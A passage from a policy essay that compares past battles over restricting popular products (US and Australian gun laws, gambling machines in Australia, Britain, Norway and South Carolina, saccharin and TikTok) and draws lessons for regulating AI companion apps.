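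Party and the 60-vote requirement mattered most in 2013. The Senate's leaders had agreed on that requirement because of a threatened filibuster (a minority's use of delay to block a vote). Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013) explains that Reid supported the proposal but voted no so that he could bring it back later. Counting him, it had 55 supporters. Winning over the other four Democrats would have brought the total to 59, still one short, so gun owners' pressure on Democrats cannot by itself account for the defeat. Republicans showed no similar change near elections, perhaps because they agreed with gun owners or because they felt the pressure all the time.

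Gun owners also benefited from the rule that every state has two senators regardless of its population. In a 2012 survey of more than 54,000 people, analyzed in *Public Opinion and the Senate Votes on Gun Control* (Schaffner, 2013), at least half of respondents wanted stricter gun laws in only 13 states. Those states held 45 percent of the population but 26 percent of the Senate's seats. Schaffner compared these figures with a vote on an assault weapons ban. They are less informative about support for background checks, which many people who opposed stricter gun laws in general still favored. The survey was also conducted before the Sandy Hook shooting.

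The 90 percent support also looked weaker when pollsters asked about the Senate vote. In Pew Research Center's *Mixed Reactions to Senate Gun Vote* (2013), 47 percent of Americans were angry or disappointed that the legislation had failed, and 39 percent were relieved or very happy. According to Reason's *Poll*, Gallup asked specifically about background checks and found that 65 percent thought the Senate should have passed the measure. Survey support for an AI safety rule may likewise shrink once the rule becomes a bill associated with a political party.

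### The ban that expired

Congress had passed a much stricter law in 1994, the federal assault weapons ban. It stopped the manufacture and sale to civilians of many semi-automatic guns with military-style features, along with magazines holding more than ten rounds. As concessions, owners could keep or sell whatever they had lawfully owned before the ban, and the ban would expire after ten years.

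The first concession left about 1.5 million exempt assault weapons and 25 million exempt magazines in circulation, according to estimates reported by Christopher Koper, a criminologist who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department in 2004. Dealers then imported nearly 5 million more magazines made before the ban. Koper found that criminals used assault weapons less often, but he found no similar decline for large magazines and thought the huge exempt stock was the likely reason.

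The second concession meant that supporters needed new majorities in both chambers to renew the ban, while gun owners only had to block renewal in one. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a ten-year renewal to a bill that would have protected gun makers from lawsuits. The NRA wanted the lawsuit protection but turned against the amended bill, which failed 90 to 8. The House never voted on renewal, and the ban lapsed that September. On the scale of outcomes, gun owners had won an exemption for existing users and then a reversal.

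Sales grew enormously afterwards. By 2022 the industry's trade association estimated that Americans had more than 24 million AR-15 and AK-type rifles. Its definition differs from the 1994 law's, so the two totals are not directly comparable. Still, the growth gave gun owners a new legal argument.

### How sales become legal protection

In District of Columbia v. Heller (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Second Amendment gives individuals a right to keep a handgun at home for self-defence. The right covers weapons "in common use" for lawful purposes, but governments may still ban weapons that are "dangerous and unusual". Handguns clearly qualified for protection because so many Americans choose them for self-defence.

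New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen (2022) made gun laws harder for governments to defend in court. Courts had often upheld these laws by weighing public safety against the burden on owners. Under Bruen, a government must instead show that its law fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. A ban on a weapon in common use is very hard to defend, however strong the evidence of harm.

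Past sales of a weapon can affect whether a legislature may ban it later. Justice Stephen Breyer objected to this in his Heller dissent. If someone invented a useful but very dangerous weapon, he wrote, lawmakers would have to ban it immediately, because they would lose the power to ban it once it became popular.

A federal appeals court developed the objection in Friedman v. Highland Park (2015), when it upheld an Illinois city's ban on assault weapons and large magazines. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that it would be absurd to uphold a ban because a weapon was rare if the ban itself had made it rare. Machine guns are an example. Congress closed the civilian market to new ones in 1986, and about 176,000 remained in lawful private hands thirty years later. Courts treat them as unusual, but in 2016 Justice Samuel Alito argued that stun guns were widely owned, citing sales in the hundreds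 of thousands.

Defenders of the test reply that the right belongs to citizens, so their lawful choices are better evidence of what they need for self-defence than a legislator's opinion. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the Highland Park case, Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, noting that roughly five million Americans owned AR-style rifles and that the overwhelming majority used them lawfully. Defenders can add that judges tolerate similar circular reasoning in other areas of law. Protection against police searches, for example, depends partly on how much privacy people expect, which depends on what the police already do.

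This is a reasonable case for giving popularity some weight, but it doesn't answer Breyer's point about timing. Two equally dangerous weapons can still get different protection because lawmakers banned one sooner than the other.

The lock-in is also incomplete. Appeals courts have upheld several assault weapons bans since Bruen. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to Maryland's ban, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the Court should take up the question soon.

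### Australia, where owners lost

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later John Howard, the conservative prime minister, persuaded every state and territory to agree to ban most civilian ownership of semi-automatic rifles and of semi-automatic and pump-action shotguns. Unlike the ban Congress passed in 1994, this one covered guns that people already owned. The government bought back and destroyed about 650,000 guns, and paid for this by temporarily raising a health levy on taxpayers.

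Tens of thousands of Australian gun owners marched in protest, and Howard wore a bulletproof vest to address one hostile crowd. The ban went ahead anyway, so the owners' opposition counts as "no effect" on the scale of outcomes. Owners had no constitutional right to appeal to, and no major party took their side. Labor supported the ban, as did the leaders of the rural National Party, Howard's coalition partner. The government paid owners compensation, so they did not also lose money. Voting is compulsory in Australia, so a passionate minority gains little from being more likely to vote.

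The ban did hurt the politicians who backed it. In 1998 a new populist party, One Nation, won almost 23 percent of the vote in Queensland, helped by rural anger over guns, and the state's National Party premier lost office. But the gun laws survived, because owners couldn't assemble a majority to repeal them.

### Guns and AI companions compared

A company that sells AI companions could try to do what the NRA did with its magazine, but faster. It could tell its users that a rule insults them as responsible adults on the same day a legislator proposes it. It could not easily copy the NRA's long history or its network of classes and shooting ranges, where members met in person for decades. The number of users would be a weaker sign that a constituency is forming than users starting to describe themselves, in similar words, as a kind of person and seeing a restriction as an attack on people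 like them.

Chatbot users would also need allies in office. Gun owners could count on 41 Republican senators in 2013, but attachment to a chatbot is not yet associated with either party. If it became associated with one, a fairly small group of users could have influence far out of proportion to its size.

Americans have no settled constitutional right to an AI companion, although companies have begun to make free-speech claims for their chatbots. Without such a right, a companion's popularity gives it political protection but not the legal protection that Heller gives handguns. Breyer's warning about timing still applies, though less strongly, because a chatbot can gain millions of users before a legislature holds its first hearing on it.

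Guns also last, so a rifle exempted in 1994 can still work today, and its owner needs nothing more from the manufacturer. Most AI companions run on a company's servers, so an exemption for existing users would work only if the company kept paying to run the old model. Models that people download and run on their own computers are more like rifles, since no company can switch them off and a government would struggle even to find the copies.

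Australia paid owners for the guns it banned, but that would be hard to repeat with AI companions. A rifle has a market price, and an owner who receives it can buy a legal gun instead. A user who has confided in a companion for two years may not consider any sum fair, and would probably find a refund of the subscription insulting.

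## Gambling machines in Australia, Britain, Norway and South Carolina

Gambling machines are the closest older parallel to software that companies tune to keep people using it. Like a chatbot, a gambling machine responds to everything its user does, and its maker can study how people behave and adjust the next version. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll did fifteen years of field research in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). The heaviest players told her they played mainly to stay in the "machine zone" rather than to win. They described it as a trance in which daily worries and other people dropped away.

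### How the machines hold players

Speed is a major reason people keep playing gambling machines. A video poker player can finish a hand every few seconds, with no dealer or other players to wait for, and if the machine takes banknotes, they don't have to stop to fetch coins. Casinos also curve their corridors, because a right-angled turn makes people stop and decide where to go.

The odds are also hard to read. Suppose each of three reels shows 22 positions, one of which is the jackpot symbol. A player might reasonably guess that the chance of lining up three jackpot symbols is 1 in 22 × 22 × 22, or 1 in 10,648. But the machine picks each reel's position from a hidden list of, say, 64 numbers, only one of which leads to the jackpot symbol, so the true chance is 1 in 262,144. The designer can also assign ten of the other numbers to the blanks just above and below the jackpot symbol, so that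 the player sees each reel stop next to the symbol ten times as often as on it.

Newer machines let people bet on many lines at once. Someone who stakes 20 credits and gets 5 back has lost 15, but the machine plays the lights and music of a win. Loyalty cards record every bet, so the casino can see which games keep each person playing. The industry calls its measure of success "time on device". If designers keep whatever lengthens play and drop the rest, they will end up with addictive machines even if none of them intended to.

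An AI model trained on users' ratings, or on how long they keep chatting, could drift the same way, and some companion apps already use engagement tactics. The Dish's *Betting Their Lives Away* (2012) quotes a gambler who told Schüll that the machine was "a lover, a friend, a date", but then corrected this to "a vacuum cleaner that sucks the life out of me". People who feel that way about a product are unlikely to campaign to defend it. Companion users may feel differently, since they get conversation and comfort.

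### Who depends on the machines and who profits

Across the four disputes below, clubs, bookmakers, charities and machine operators defended the gambling machines. Heavy players did not visibly join them in any of the four. Governments that taxed the machines also had reasons to go slowly. These groups all relied on money from players who were dependent on the machines.

Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, estimated that about 600,000 people played poker machines at least weekly. About 95,000 of them were problem gamblers, who accounted for around 40 percent of all spending on the machines. The clubs used the same 95,000 in a statement published as TAGG's *WILKIE’S POKIE REFORMS SET TO FAIL*, but divided it by the 5 million people who played at all in a year, which made problem gamblers 2 percent of players instead of 15 percent. Based on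 both sets of figures, the average problem gambler spent about 34 times as much as the average other player.

A rule that helped problem gamblers would therefore hurt the venues badly. The NZ Herald reported on trials in South Australia in which players set their own limits and were warned as they neared them. The warnings cut problem gamblers' net turnover by 56 percent and recreational gamblers' by 5 percent. If the whole country had responded like that, machine revenue would have fallen by about a quarter (56 percent of the 40 percent that came from problem gamblers, plus 5 percent of the other 60), and nearly nine tenths of the fall would have come from problem gamblers. The clubs objected that nobody in Australia had trialled a mandatory scheme, and people might well behave differently when they have no choice. Still, a loss of that size would give the industry a reason to fight a measure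 that most of its customers would barely notice.

### Australia: a few marginal seats

The 2010 election left no party with a majority. Julia Gillard's Labor government needed the vote of Andrew Wilkie, an independent MP from Tasmania. His conditions included mandatory pre-commitment, under which every player would need a registered card and would set a limit on their losses in advance.

The resistance came mainly from registered clubs, which are social and sporting associations that fund much of their activity with machine revenue. In their statement, the clubs claimed 10.5 million memberships and said that clubs and pubs employed 268,000 people. Crikey reported that the first round of advertising, aimed at club members, called the plan "Un-Australian" and said gamblers would need "a licence to punt". A second round, for the general public, used the slogan "Won't work, will hurt" and opened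 with two well-known rugby league commentators. The clubs also delivered leaflets to homes in the electorates of three independent MPs. By then the campaign had cost A$2 million, a tenth of the sum people had been talking about.

Ordinary gamblers and club members were the audience for the campaign, and some of them presumably agreed with it, but the clubs paid for it and wrote its messages. Anthony Ball, who ran Clubs Australia, told Crikey that "we can mobilise huge numbers of people". Panichi (2013), in *The lobby group that got more bang for its buck*, writes that targeting marginal seats broke with the usual picture of lobbyists making deals in private.

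A national study in 2011 found 74 percent support for mandatory pre-commitment, according to The Conversation's *When it comes to election campaigns is the gambling lobby all bark*. But national support did little to reassure MPs with slim majorities in towns where the club was the main place to go out.

In November 2011 the Speaker, a Labor MP, resigned, and Peter Slipper left the opposition to replace him. Labor regained one vote and the opposition lost one, so Gillard no longer needed Wilkie's support. The clubs' campaign had already given her government a reason to retreat, but it did so only after this change. In January 2012 it announced a trial instead of a national scheme, and Wilkie withdrew his support.

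The new commitments were much weaker. Machines made from 2013 would have to be capable of mandatory pre-commitment, and most machines would join a linked system by the end of 2016 (Biggs 2012). Gillard presented the trial as a return to the Productivity Commission's advice. The Conversation's *Pokies reforms explained* points out that the commission had also recommended a A$1 limit on bets and a A$20 limit on the cash a player could load, without a trial of either, and that the government kept rejecting both. Jenny Macklin, the minister responsible, satisfied Wilkie by adding a clause to ensure that the machines could switch to mandatory limits later. Parliament passed the law in late 2012.

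Labor lost the 2013 election. Within two months the new minister, Kevin Andrews, moved to repeal the reforms, and the repeal became law in 2014. The Conversation's *Paying the piper and calling the tune* records three donations from New South Wales clubs to Andrews' campaigns, totalling A$40,000. Andrews had opposed the regulation of poker machines before the election, so the donations look more like support for an ally than an attempt to buy a vote. On the scale of outcomes, the clubs first got the reforms diluted and then got them reversed.

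The clubs may have had less electoral power than they claimed. In 2016 the Labor government of the Australian Capital Territory, which contains Canberra, decided to let the casino buy 200 machine licences from clubs. The clubs promised to campaign hard against the decision, but Labor still won the election. However, that dispute was over who would own the machines, and the result in one small territory is weak evidence about marginal seats in New South Wales. In *Why the pokies keep beating Australians* (Costello, 2025), a veteran campaigner still blames the industry's wealth and political influence for blocking changes that most Australians want.

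### Britain: six months' takings

Fixed-odds betting terminals offered roulette and similar games in British betting shops. A customer could stake up to £100 every 20 seconds, or £18,000 in an hour. The government consulted on lowering the maximum stake to between £2 and £50, according to Out-Law News' *Maximum stakes on fixed-odds betting terminals to be reduced, says UK government*. In May 2018 it chose £2, the strictest option, which cut the hourly maximum to £360.

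The bookmakers had lost on the size of the cut, but its date was not yet set. In the October 2018 budget the chancellor set it for October 2019, although many supporters of the cut had expected April. Tracey Crouch, the sports minister, resigned. In her letter, quoted in Speaker Politics' *Sports minister Tracey Crouch quits after row over betting machine crackdown*, she blamed the delay on "commitments made by others to those with registered interests". She also wrote that people would lose over £1.6 billion on the machines between the announcement and the change. At that rate, nearly £100 million a month, a six-month delay was worth more than half a billion pounds in takings.

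Ministers defended the later date by saying that betting shops needed time to plan for job losses and that the Treasury needed to replace the tax it collected on the terminals. PoliticsHome's *Blow for Theresa May as Tracey Crouch resigns as minister over delay* quotes a minister warning that without new money "public services will have less funding". CMS's *Disappointing result for the online gaming industry* reports that the government raised the tax on online casino games from 15 to 21 percent to replace the lost revenue.

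The plan to delay the stake cut lasted two weeks. Theresa May's government had no majority of its own, and several former ministers from the governing party, including Boris Johnson and Iain Duncan Smith, tabled amendments to restore the April date. Public Gaming (2018) reports that the government gave in and brought both the cut and the tax rise forward to April. Wright (2018), the culture secretary, said the cut was meant to stop extreme losses by those who could least afford them. It took effect on 1 April 2019, so the bookmakers' final resistance did not change the outcome.

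The Treasury had protected its revenue by relying a little less on betting shops and a little more on online gambling, which people can do at home at any hour. A finance ministry that covers its losses this way may be slower to restrict the next product.

### Norway: paying the charities

Norwegian law gave charities and other good causes the sole right to profit from slot machines, and private companies ran most of the machines for them. By 2001 there were about 19,000, many in supermarkets and shopping centres where children could reach them. In 2005 the machines supplied a third of the Norwegian Cancer Society's revenue and more than half of the Red Cross's, according to Medindia's *Charity slot machines a thing of the past in Norway*.

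In June 2002 the Norwegian government proposed to confine the machines to premises that controlled who came in. Operators and charities objected strongly. The largest of them estimated that charities' annual income from the machines would fall from 880 million kroner to between 200 and 400 million, according to the parliamentary committee report *Innst. O. nr. 124 (2002-2003)*.

Four months later the government proposed a more drastic plan that the charities could accept. The state lottery company, Norsk Tipping, would take over all the machines, and charities would receive 18 percent of its entire surplus, including the money from lotteries and sports betting. Their income would no longer depend on slot machines in particular. The Red Cross, which ran the country's largest machine business, backed the idea of a single operator. Parliament approved the plan in 2003.

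The government limited the compensation by basing it on the charities' machine income in 2001 and refusing to pay for later growth. *Changes in Norwegian gambling habits and the influence of the ban*, a study by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, shows that stakes on the machines more than tripled from 8.6 billion kroner in 2001 to 27.8 billion in 2005, so the early baseline kept the cost of compensation from rising with gambling. The charities then had no income from machines or from Norsk Tipping between July 2007 and the end of 2008, so the government provided an extra billion kroner for 2008 and 2009, as described in the Norwegian Government's *Frivillighetsmilliard* (2007).

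Private operators got no such deal and went to court. They ultimately lost, with rulings against them in the Norwegian Supreme Court and the court of the European Free Trade Association, but the case delayed the change by about eighteen months. Meanwhile, the state banned banknotes in the machines in July 2006 and removed all the machines at the end of June 2007.

The delay hurt the operators. Norway's 2003 plan allowed for about 10,000 state machines, but those installed, mainly from 2009, numbered only about a fifth of the old total. They required a player card and enforced a maximum loss. By June 2007, 209 mayors had signed an appeal against slot machines. A Christian Democrat on the committee that produced Stortinget's *Innst. S. nr. 279 (2006-2007)* said that they were working with gambling addicts to get rid of all the machines. A gamblers' support group also wanted a total ban. Dependent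 users did enter politics in this case, but in favour of removing the product.

### What happened to Norway's players

*Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) combined telephone surveys conducted twice a year from 2005 to 2018. The surveys asked 28,251 people in total which games they had played in the previous twelve months.

| Type of gambling | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
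|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| Slot machines or their state replacements | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online casino games and similar | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

Slot machine play fell by 17 percentage points between the first two periods. The last three rows together rose by only about 2 points, even assuming that nobody is counted in more than one. This suggests that few players moved elsewhere at first, although the surveys counted players and not how much they spent. Calls to the national gambling helpline fell from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008, a steeper drop than the one-third fall in the industry's revenue.

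These surveys had no comparison country and very low response rates (about 10 percent in 2010), and gambling was also declining in Sweden and Denmark. Better evidence comes from Lund's *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009), which surveyed the same 1,293 machine players shortly before and a few months after the removal. Afterward, the players gambled less, even the most active ones, and had fewer problems. Lund found no sign that they had switched to other games or to illegal machines.

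SINTEF's results were more mixed. In its separate population surveys, 0.7 percent of people were problem gamblers in 2007 and 0.8 percent in 2008, but the surveys could have detected a change only if the rate had halved or doubled. SINTEF also interviewed 22 people with gambling problems who had played the machines. Five had stopped before the ban, nine stopped or cut down a lot because of it, and eight gambled as much as before or more, some of them on internet slots or bingo machines. In a follow-up survey, over half of 35 former weekly players were glad that the machines had gone.

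Removing the machines probably helped most heavy players, but left a minority who found other ways to gamble. In later surveys by other researchers, 3.0 percent of Norwegians were moderate-risk or problem gamblers in 2013 and 4.5 percent in 2019, as mobile gambling spread. Evidence on what happens when governments restrict gambling is scarce. The Nordic Welfare Centre quotes the researcher Ingeborg Rossow as saying she knows of only four empirical examples, two of them American.

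### South Carolina: an election won and an industry lost

Video poker spread through South Carolina after a little-noticed change to state law in 1986 allowed cash payouts. By the late 1990s the state had more than 30,000 machines, many of them in convenience stores and petrol stations. The Republican governor, David Beasley, tried to ban them. In 1998 machine operators spent millions of dollars to defeat him, and he lost to the Democrat Jim Hodges by about eight points. Their money was only part of the reason. Hodges had also promised a popular lottery to pay for education, and Beasley had angered some conservatives by proposing to take the Confederate flag down from the statehouse dome.

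The victory protected the industry for less than two years. In 1999 the legislature passed a law to end video poker in July 2000 unless voters chose to keep it in a referendum that November. A machine operator challenged the law, and in October the state's Supreme Court ruled that legislators could not hand their lawmaking power to voters. The court struck out the referendum but left the ban in place, so the industry lost its last chance to campaign.

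Operators switched off the machines on schedule. They received no compensation, and the state's Supreme Court rejected the argument that the ban had taken their property. The state had little revenue to lose, because it collected mainly licence fees. Voters approved the lottery in November 2000, and it raised much more public money than video poker had.

### What broke the resistance

| | Australia | Britain | Norway | South Carolina |
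|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main defenders | Clubs | Bookmakers | Private operators, and charities at first | Operators |
| Compensation | No lasting substitute for clubs' revenue | None for bookmakers | Share of lottery surplus for charities | None |
| Replacement | None | Higher tax on online games | State machines with loss limits | State lottery, from 2002 |
| Courts | No decisive role | No decisive role | Delayed removal, then upheld it | Struck out the referendum and kept the ban |
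| Timing | Reform lost its pivotal vote | Rebels had a pivotal vote | Delay made the rules stricter | Ban followed an election defeat |
| Outcome | Dilution, then reversal | No effect | Delay | Delay, then no effect |

British bookmakers and South Carolina's operators lost without compensation, so it was not essential. In Norway it mattered because it broke the alliance between the private operators, who had the machines, and the charities, who had the public's sympathy. Once the charities had a safer income, the operators had to fight alone. *Gambling and gambling policy in Norway* (Rossow and Hansen, 2016) lists compensation and media coverage of gambling problems among the factors that may have made the restrictions politically possible.

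Australia's clubs resembled both groups, because they were popular local institutions that also ran the machines. This meant nobody could buy off the sympathetic half of the alliance separately. The Australian Capital Territory (ACT) is now trying to separate the clubs from their machines, and its government's *Panel Report Independent Inquiry into ACT Clubs* examines how clubs could keep going with far fewer machines.

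In *Money over misery*, Jensen compares Norway with liberal Denmark and offers a less flattering explanation for Norway's success. Jensen argues that governments put reducing addiction first only when the state doesn't directly benefit from the gambling. Norway's reforms in the early 1990s had accidentally left the state without a share of the machine revenue. South Carolina fits this explanation well. Britain fits less well, because the Treasury did benefit and the cut still went ahead, though only with another tax to replace the lost revenue. In Australia, taxes on poker machines go to the states, so the federal government had little revenue to protect, but it still retreated. Not depending on the revenue may make reform easier, but a government still needs enough votes to pass it.

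For AI companions, this suggests finding out early who shares in the revenue. A school system or charity that receives a cut of companion subscriptions would be a far more persuasive opponent of a safety rule than the company itself. Providing a replacement quickly may also matter more than it did in Norway, where players went without most machines for over a year, because a user who suddenly loses a confidant may not be able to wait that long for a safer one.

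Compensation can also create a constituency. Norway's charities still receive a fixed share of Norsk Tipping's surplus, and in March 2025 sports associations and other groups in at least four counties campaigned against a proposal to end its monopoly. Public Gaming's *Norwegian counties launch campaign to defend Norsk Tipping gambling monopoly* (2025) quotes their shared slogan, "We can't gamble away", followed by the sums each county stood to lose. Gambling money had once led groups to protect the old machines, but now it gave them a reason to defend the stricter system that replaced them. A levy on AI companies that paid for popular causes might win similar support for a safety rule, though the supporters would also have a stake in the companies' continued growth.

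## Saccharin and TikTok: consumers against a ban

Heavy gamblers did little to defend the machines they played, but American users of saccharin and TikTok flooded Congress with complaints when the federal government threatened to ban either product. Saccharin users won, while TikTok users lost in Congress and the Supreme Court but kept the app anyway, mostly for reasons that had little to do with their complaints.

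### The rats and the law

By 1978 some 50 to 70 million Americans regularly used the calorie-free sweetener saccharin, mostly in diet drinks, according to *The Regulation of Artificial Sweeteners* (Cummings, 1984), a doctoral thesis that the tobacco company Philip Morris paid for. They had no alternative, since the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had banned the main rival, cyclamate, in 1969 because it appeared to cause cancer in animals.

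A 1958 law, the Delaney clause, prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Priebe and Kauffman, in *Making Governmental Policy under Conditions of Scientific Uncertainty*, describe the Canadian experiment that triggered the clause. One group of rats ate pure saccharin, another ate an impurity left over from manufacturing, and a control group ate no saccharin. The saccharin group had significantly more cancer than the other two, so the impurity was not the cause. On 9 March 1977 the FDA proposed a ban.

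To prevent panic, the agency said that a person would have to drink 800 cans of diet soda a day to match the rats' dose. This made the experiment sound absurd, but large doses let researchers detect harms that would be too rare at normal doses to show up in a small test. A substance that gives cancer to 1 in 10,000 users would cause 5,000 cancers among 50 million people, yet a test on 100 rats at a human dose would almost certainly find none. Researchers therefore raise the dose and assume that smaller doses do the same kind of harm less often.

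### Who wrote the letters

Within two weeks shoppers were emptying the shelves of diet products, and one man asked a Houston supermarket for 1,000 cases of Sweet'N Low. Time reported that in some congressional offices, two of every three letters and phone calls that week were about saccharin. By October, members of Congress had introduced 62 bills to amend or repeal the Delaney clause.

Companies prompted many of the letters. Cummings describes a publicity campaign by the diet food industry that attacked the animal tests and presented saccharin as a medical necessity for ten million diabetics. Two diabetes charities organised letter-writing by their members. Industry money also supported a new association of scientists that disputed the evidence. Bottlers had a profitable market to protect, because saccharin cost them less than sugar and diet soda sold for the same price as ordinary soda.

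The rush to the shops suggests that the industry was amplifying an attachment that already existed. The ban on cyclamate eight years earlier had caused much less trouble, even though many of the same companies used cyclamate. In a 1969 survey, 87 percent of people said they were grateful to the government for protecting them from cyclamate, but only 16 percent said so about saccharin in 1977. Cummings attributes much of the difference to the lack of a substitute for saccharin. In 1969 people could switch to drinks containing saccharin, which Coca-Cola and Pepsi promptly advertised as "cyclamate-free". Americans had also lost a good deal of trust in their government between the two bans, so the lack of a substitute may not fully explain the difference.

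Canada compromised by banning saccharin in soft drinks but letting pharmacies sell it, so people could still sweeten their own. Most American consumer groups that supported the ban would have accepted something similar. But that compromise would not have helped the bottlers, and many dieters and diabetics wanted the convenience of a ready-made drink.

### A moratorium that kept being renewed

In November 1977 Congress imposed an 18-month moratorium on the FDA's proposed saccharin ban. It also ordered more research and required a label warning that saccharin caused cancer in laboratory animals. The Senate vote was 87 to 7, according to Reason's *Saccharin Saga*. Congress then extended the moratorium repeatedly, and *Public Law 99-46* (1985) carried it to May 1987. The FDA formally dropped its proposal in 1991, which turned the delay into a reversal.

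The victory was limited, because Congress never passed any of the bills to change the Delaney clause. One Senate aide told Time that members dreaded "voting how much cancer is to be allowed in food". Public anger also faded. Cummings cites surveys in which support for keeping the clause rose from 27 percent in 1977 to 48 percent in 1982. The food industry kept lobbying for a looser law, but the letter writers already had the diet drinks they wanted.

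The FDA approved a substitute sweetener, aspartame, in 1981 and allowed it in soft drinks in 1983. This weakened the main argument for the moratorium, but Congress extended it again in 1985, by which time leaving saccharin alone had become the easy choice.

### The consumers were right

Later research showed that the rat results did not apply to people. Very large doses of sodium saccharin cause crystals to form in rats' urine, which injure the bladder lining. The cells multiply to repair the damage, and tumours can follow. Human urine has a different composition, so this does not happen in people. According to Diabetic Gourmet, a website for people with diabetes, a sodium salt of vitamin C has similar effects in rats.

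In May 2000 the federal government removed saccharin from its list of carcinogens, after a review that the diet industry's trade association had requested. Congress abolished the warning label that December. Packaging World's *Saccharin warning labels removed* reports that Congress acted through a spending bill, without hearings, and that a consumer group still advised people to avoid saccharin.

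The people who blocked the saccharin ban were therefore right about the risk. The ban would have deprived millions of people of something they valued and, as far as anyone has been able to show, prevented no cancers. A blocked safety rule is not always a political failure.

They were also lucky that their complaint about the dose turned out to be broadly right, because nobody in 1977 knew how saccharin caused the tumours. The evidence from people was mixed. One Canadian study found more bladder cancer among men who used saccharin, though not among women, while an American study found no significant difference. Late in 1978 the National Academy of Sciences judged that saccharin might well cause cancer in people, and in 1984 Cummings still thought that newer research had strengthened the case against it.

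Congress kept extending the moratorium anyway. The same letters would probably have kept saccharin on the market even if it had been dangerous. The result was good because saccharin was harmless, which Congress didn't know when it acted.

The moratorium's design still had merits. It funded research, warned consumers in the meantime and expired unless Congress voted again. Waiting also did fairly little harm if the risk was small. In a crude calculation in 1977, Resources for the Future, a research institute, found that the benefits of avoiding excess weight could balance the risk of cancer. A moratorium would work less well for an AI companion. Saccharin did not change between 1977 and 2000, but a company may replace its model several times before researchers finish studying the first one.

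### TikTok's message to its users

TikTok, a short-video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, had about 170 million American users. American officials feared that the Chinese government could obtain users' data or influence what they saw. President Trump tried to force a sale in 2020, and courts blocked his accompanying restrictions on the app. A Senate bill in 2023 had 26 co-sponsors but did not pass, according to The Dispatch.

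A small group in the House then spent nearly a year preparing another bill in secret, largely to keep lobbyists away. TikTok's users influenced the bill before they knew it existed. The New York Times' *‘Thunder Run’* (2024) reports that White House officials wanted ByteDance to sell the app rather than see it banned, partly because it was so popular.

The sponsors published the TikTok bill on 5 March 2024. Within two days TikTok was showing users a notice that warned of a "total ban", asked for their ZIP code and directed them to call their representative. Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024) quotes an aide whose office turned its phones off because it was getting so many calls. Platformer's *A new TikTok ban gains steam* reports that some users said they had to call or restart the app to get past the notice, although TikTok said they could close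 it. Some callers seemed to be children, and a letter from the leaders of the House China Select Committee (2024) cites a report that one child had threatened suicide.

On 7 March a House committee approved the bill by 50 votes to 0, and six days later the full House passed it by 352 to 65. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, one of the bill's sponsors, said the calls had turned "a lot of lean yeses into hell yeses". The committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, said the calls had exposed how far TikTok could "manipulate and target a message", as Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails* reports.

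Uber, Google and other companies had also used their apps to recruit users as lobbyists. TikTok's problem was that critics had already accused it of being able to steer Americans' political behaviour, and its campaign gave the lawmakers about to vote evidence that it could. A diabetic's letter about saccharin, by contrast, did not support the claim that saccharin caused cancer.

The claim that the campaign backfired comes mostly from the bill's supporters, who had a reason to make it. Krishnamoorthi was talking about members who already leaned towards voting yes, and the bill had White House backing and around 50 named supporters in the House when it was introduced. The calls failed to stop the bill. They may have strengthened support for it, but there is little sign that they created that support.

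### A law without majority support

Congress acted while public support for a TikTok ban was falling, according to Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (2025) and, for autumn 2023, the Press Herald.

| Pew survey | American adults who supported a ban |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50% |
| Autumn 2023 | 38% |
| Summer 2024 | 32% |
| February–March 2025 | 34% |

Two thirds of the drop between March 2023 and summer 2024 had happened by autumn 2023. TikTok's notice and Trump's public opposition to the bill both came in March 2024, so neither can have started the drop.

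In the 2025 survey, 12 percent of TikTok users supported a ban, compared with 45 percent of non-users. But only 32 percent of all adults opposed one and another 33 percent were unsure, so members of Congress could reasonably doubt that many voters would punish them for supporting a ban. Among opponents, 48 percent mentioned people who relied on TikTok for income and 74 percent gave free speech as a major reason, which suggests that even people who enjoy a product may prefer to defend it on principle.

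The Senate passed the measure in April 2024 by 79 votes to 18, as part of a foreign aid package. ByteDance had until 19 January 2025 to sell. TikTok and a group of its users sued, arguing that the law violated their right to free speech.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline. It accepted that an effective ban would burden the speech of 170 million people, but found that the law targeted foreign control rather than a particular message, and that the government had a strong interest in keeping those users' data from China. Popularity had been a reason to protect handguns in *Heller*, but TikTok's popularity counted partly against it, because more users meant more data at risk.

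### Why the app survived

President Biden, who was about to leave office, said he would not enforce the deadline. TikTok shut down in the United States anyway on the evening of 18 January, then returned the next day after Trump promised to delay the law. Apple and Google, which faced huge fines for distributing the app, kept it out of their app stores until mid-February.

The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was making progress. Trump issued a series of orders that delayed enforcement for about a year. The Verge asked nearly a dozen current and former lawmakers who had helped pass the law for comment, and only one commented.

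In January 2026, ByteDance completed a deal that gave control of TikTok's American business to a joint venture whose managing investors are Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi firm MGX (Rozen 2026, *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House*). ByteDance kept 19.9 percent. Users never had to switch to a new app (Masnick, Bode and colleagues 2026, *tiktok ban*).

The result was a delay of about a year and perhaps weaker restrictions. The law forbids ByteDance to cooperate with the American business on the algorithm that recommends videos, but the company has disclosed few details of the deal. According to Kommersant (2026), a House committee is due to question TikTok on 15 December 2026 about Chinese influence over the algorithm.

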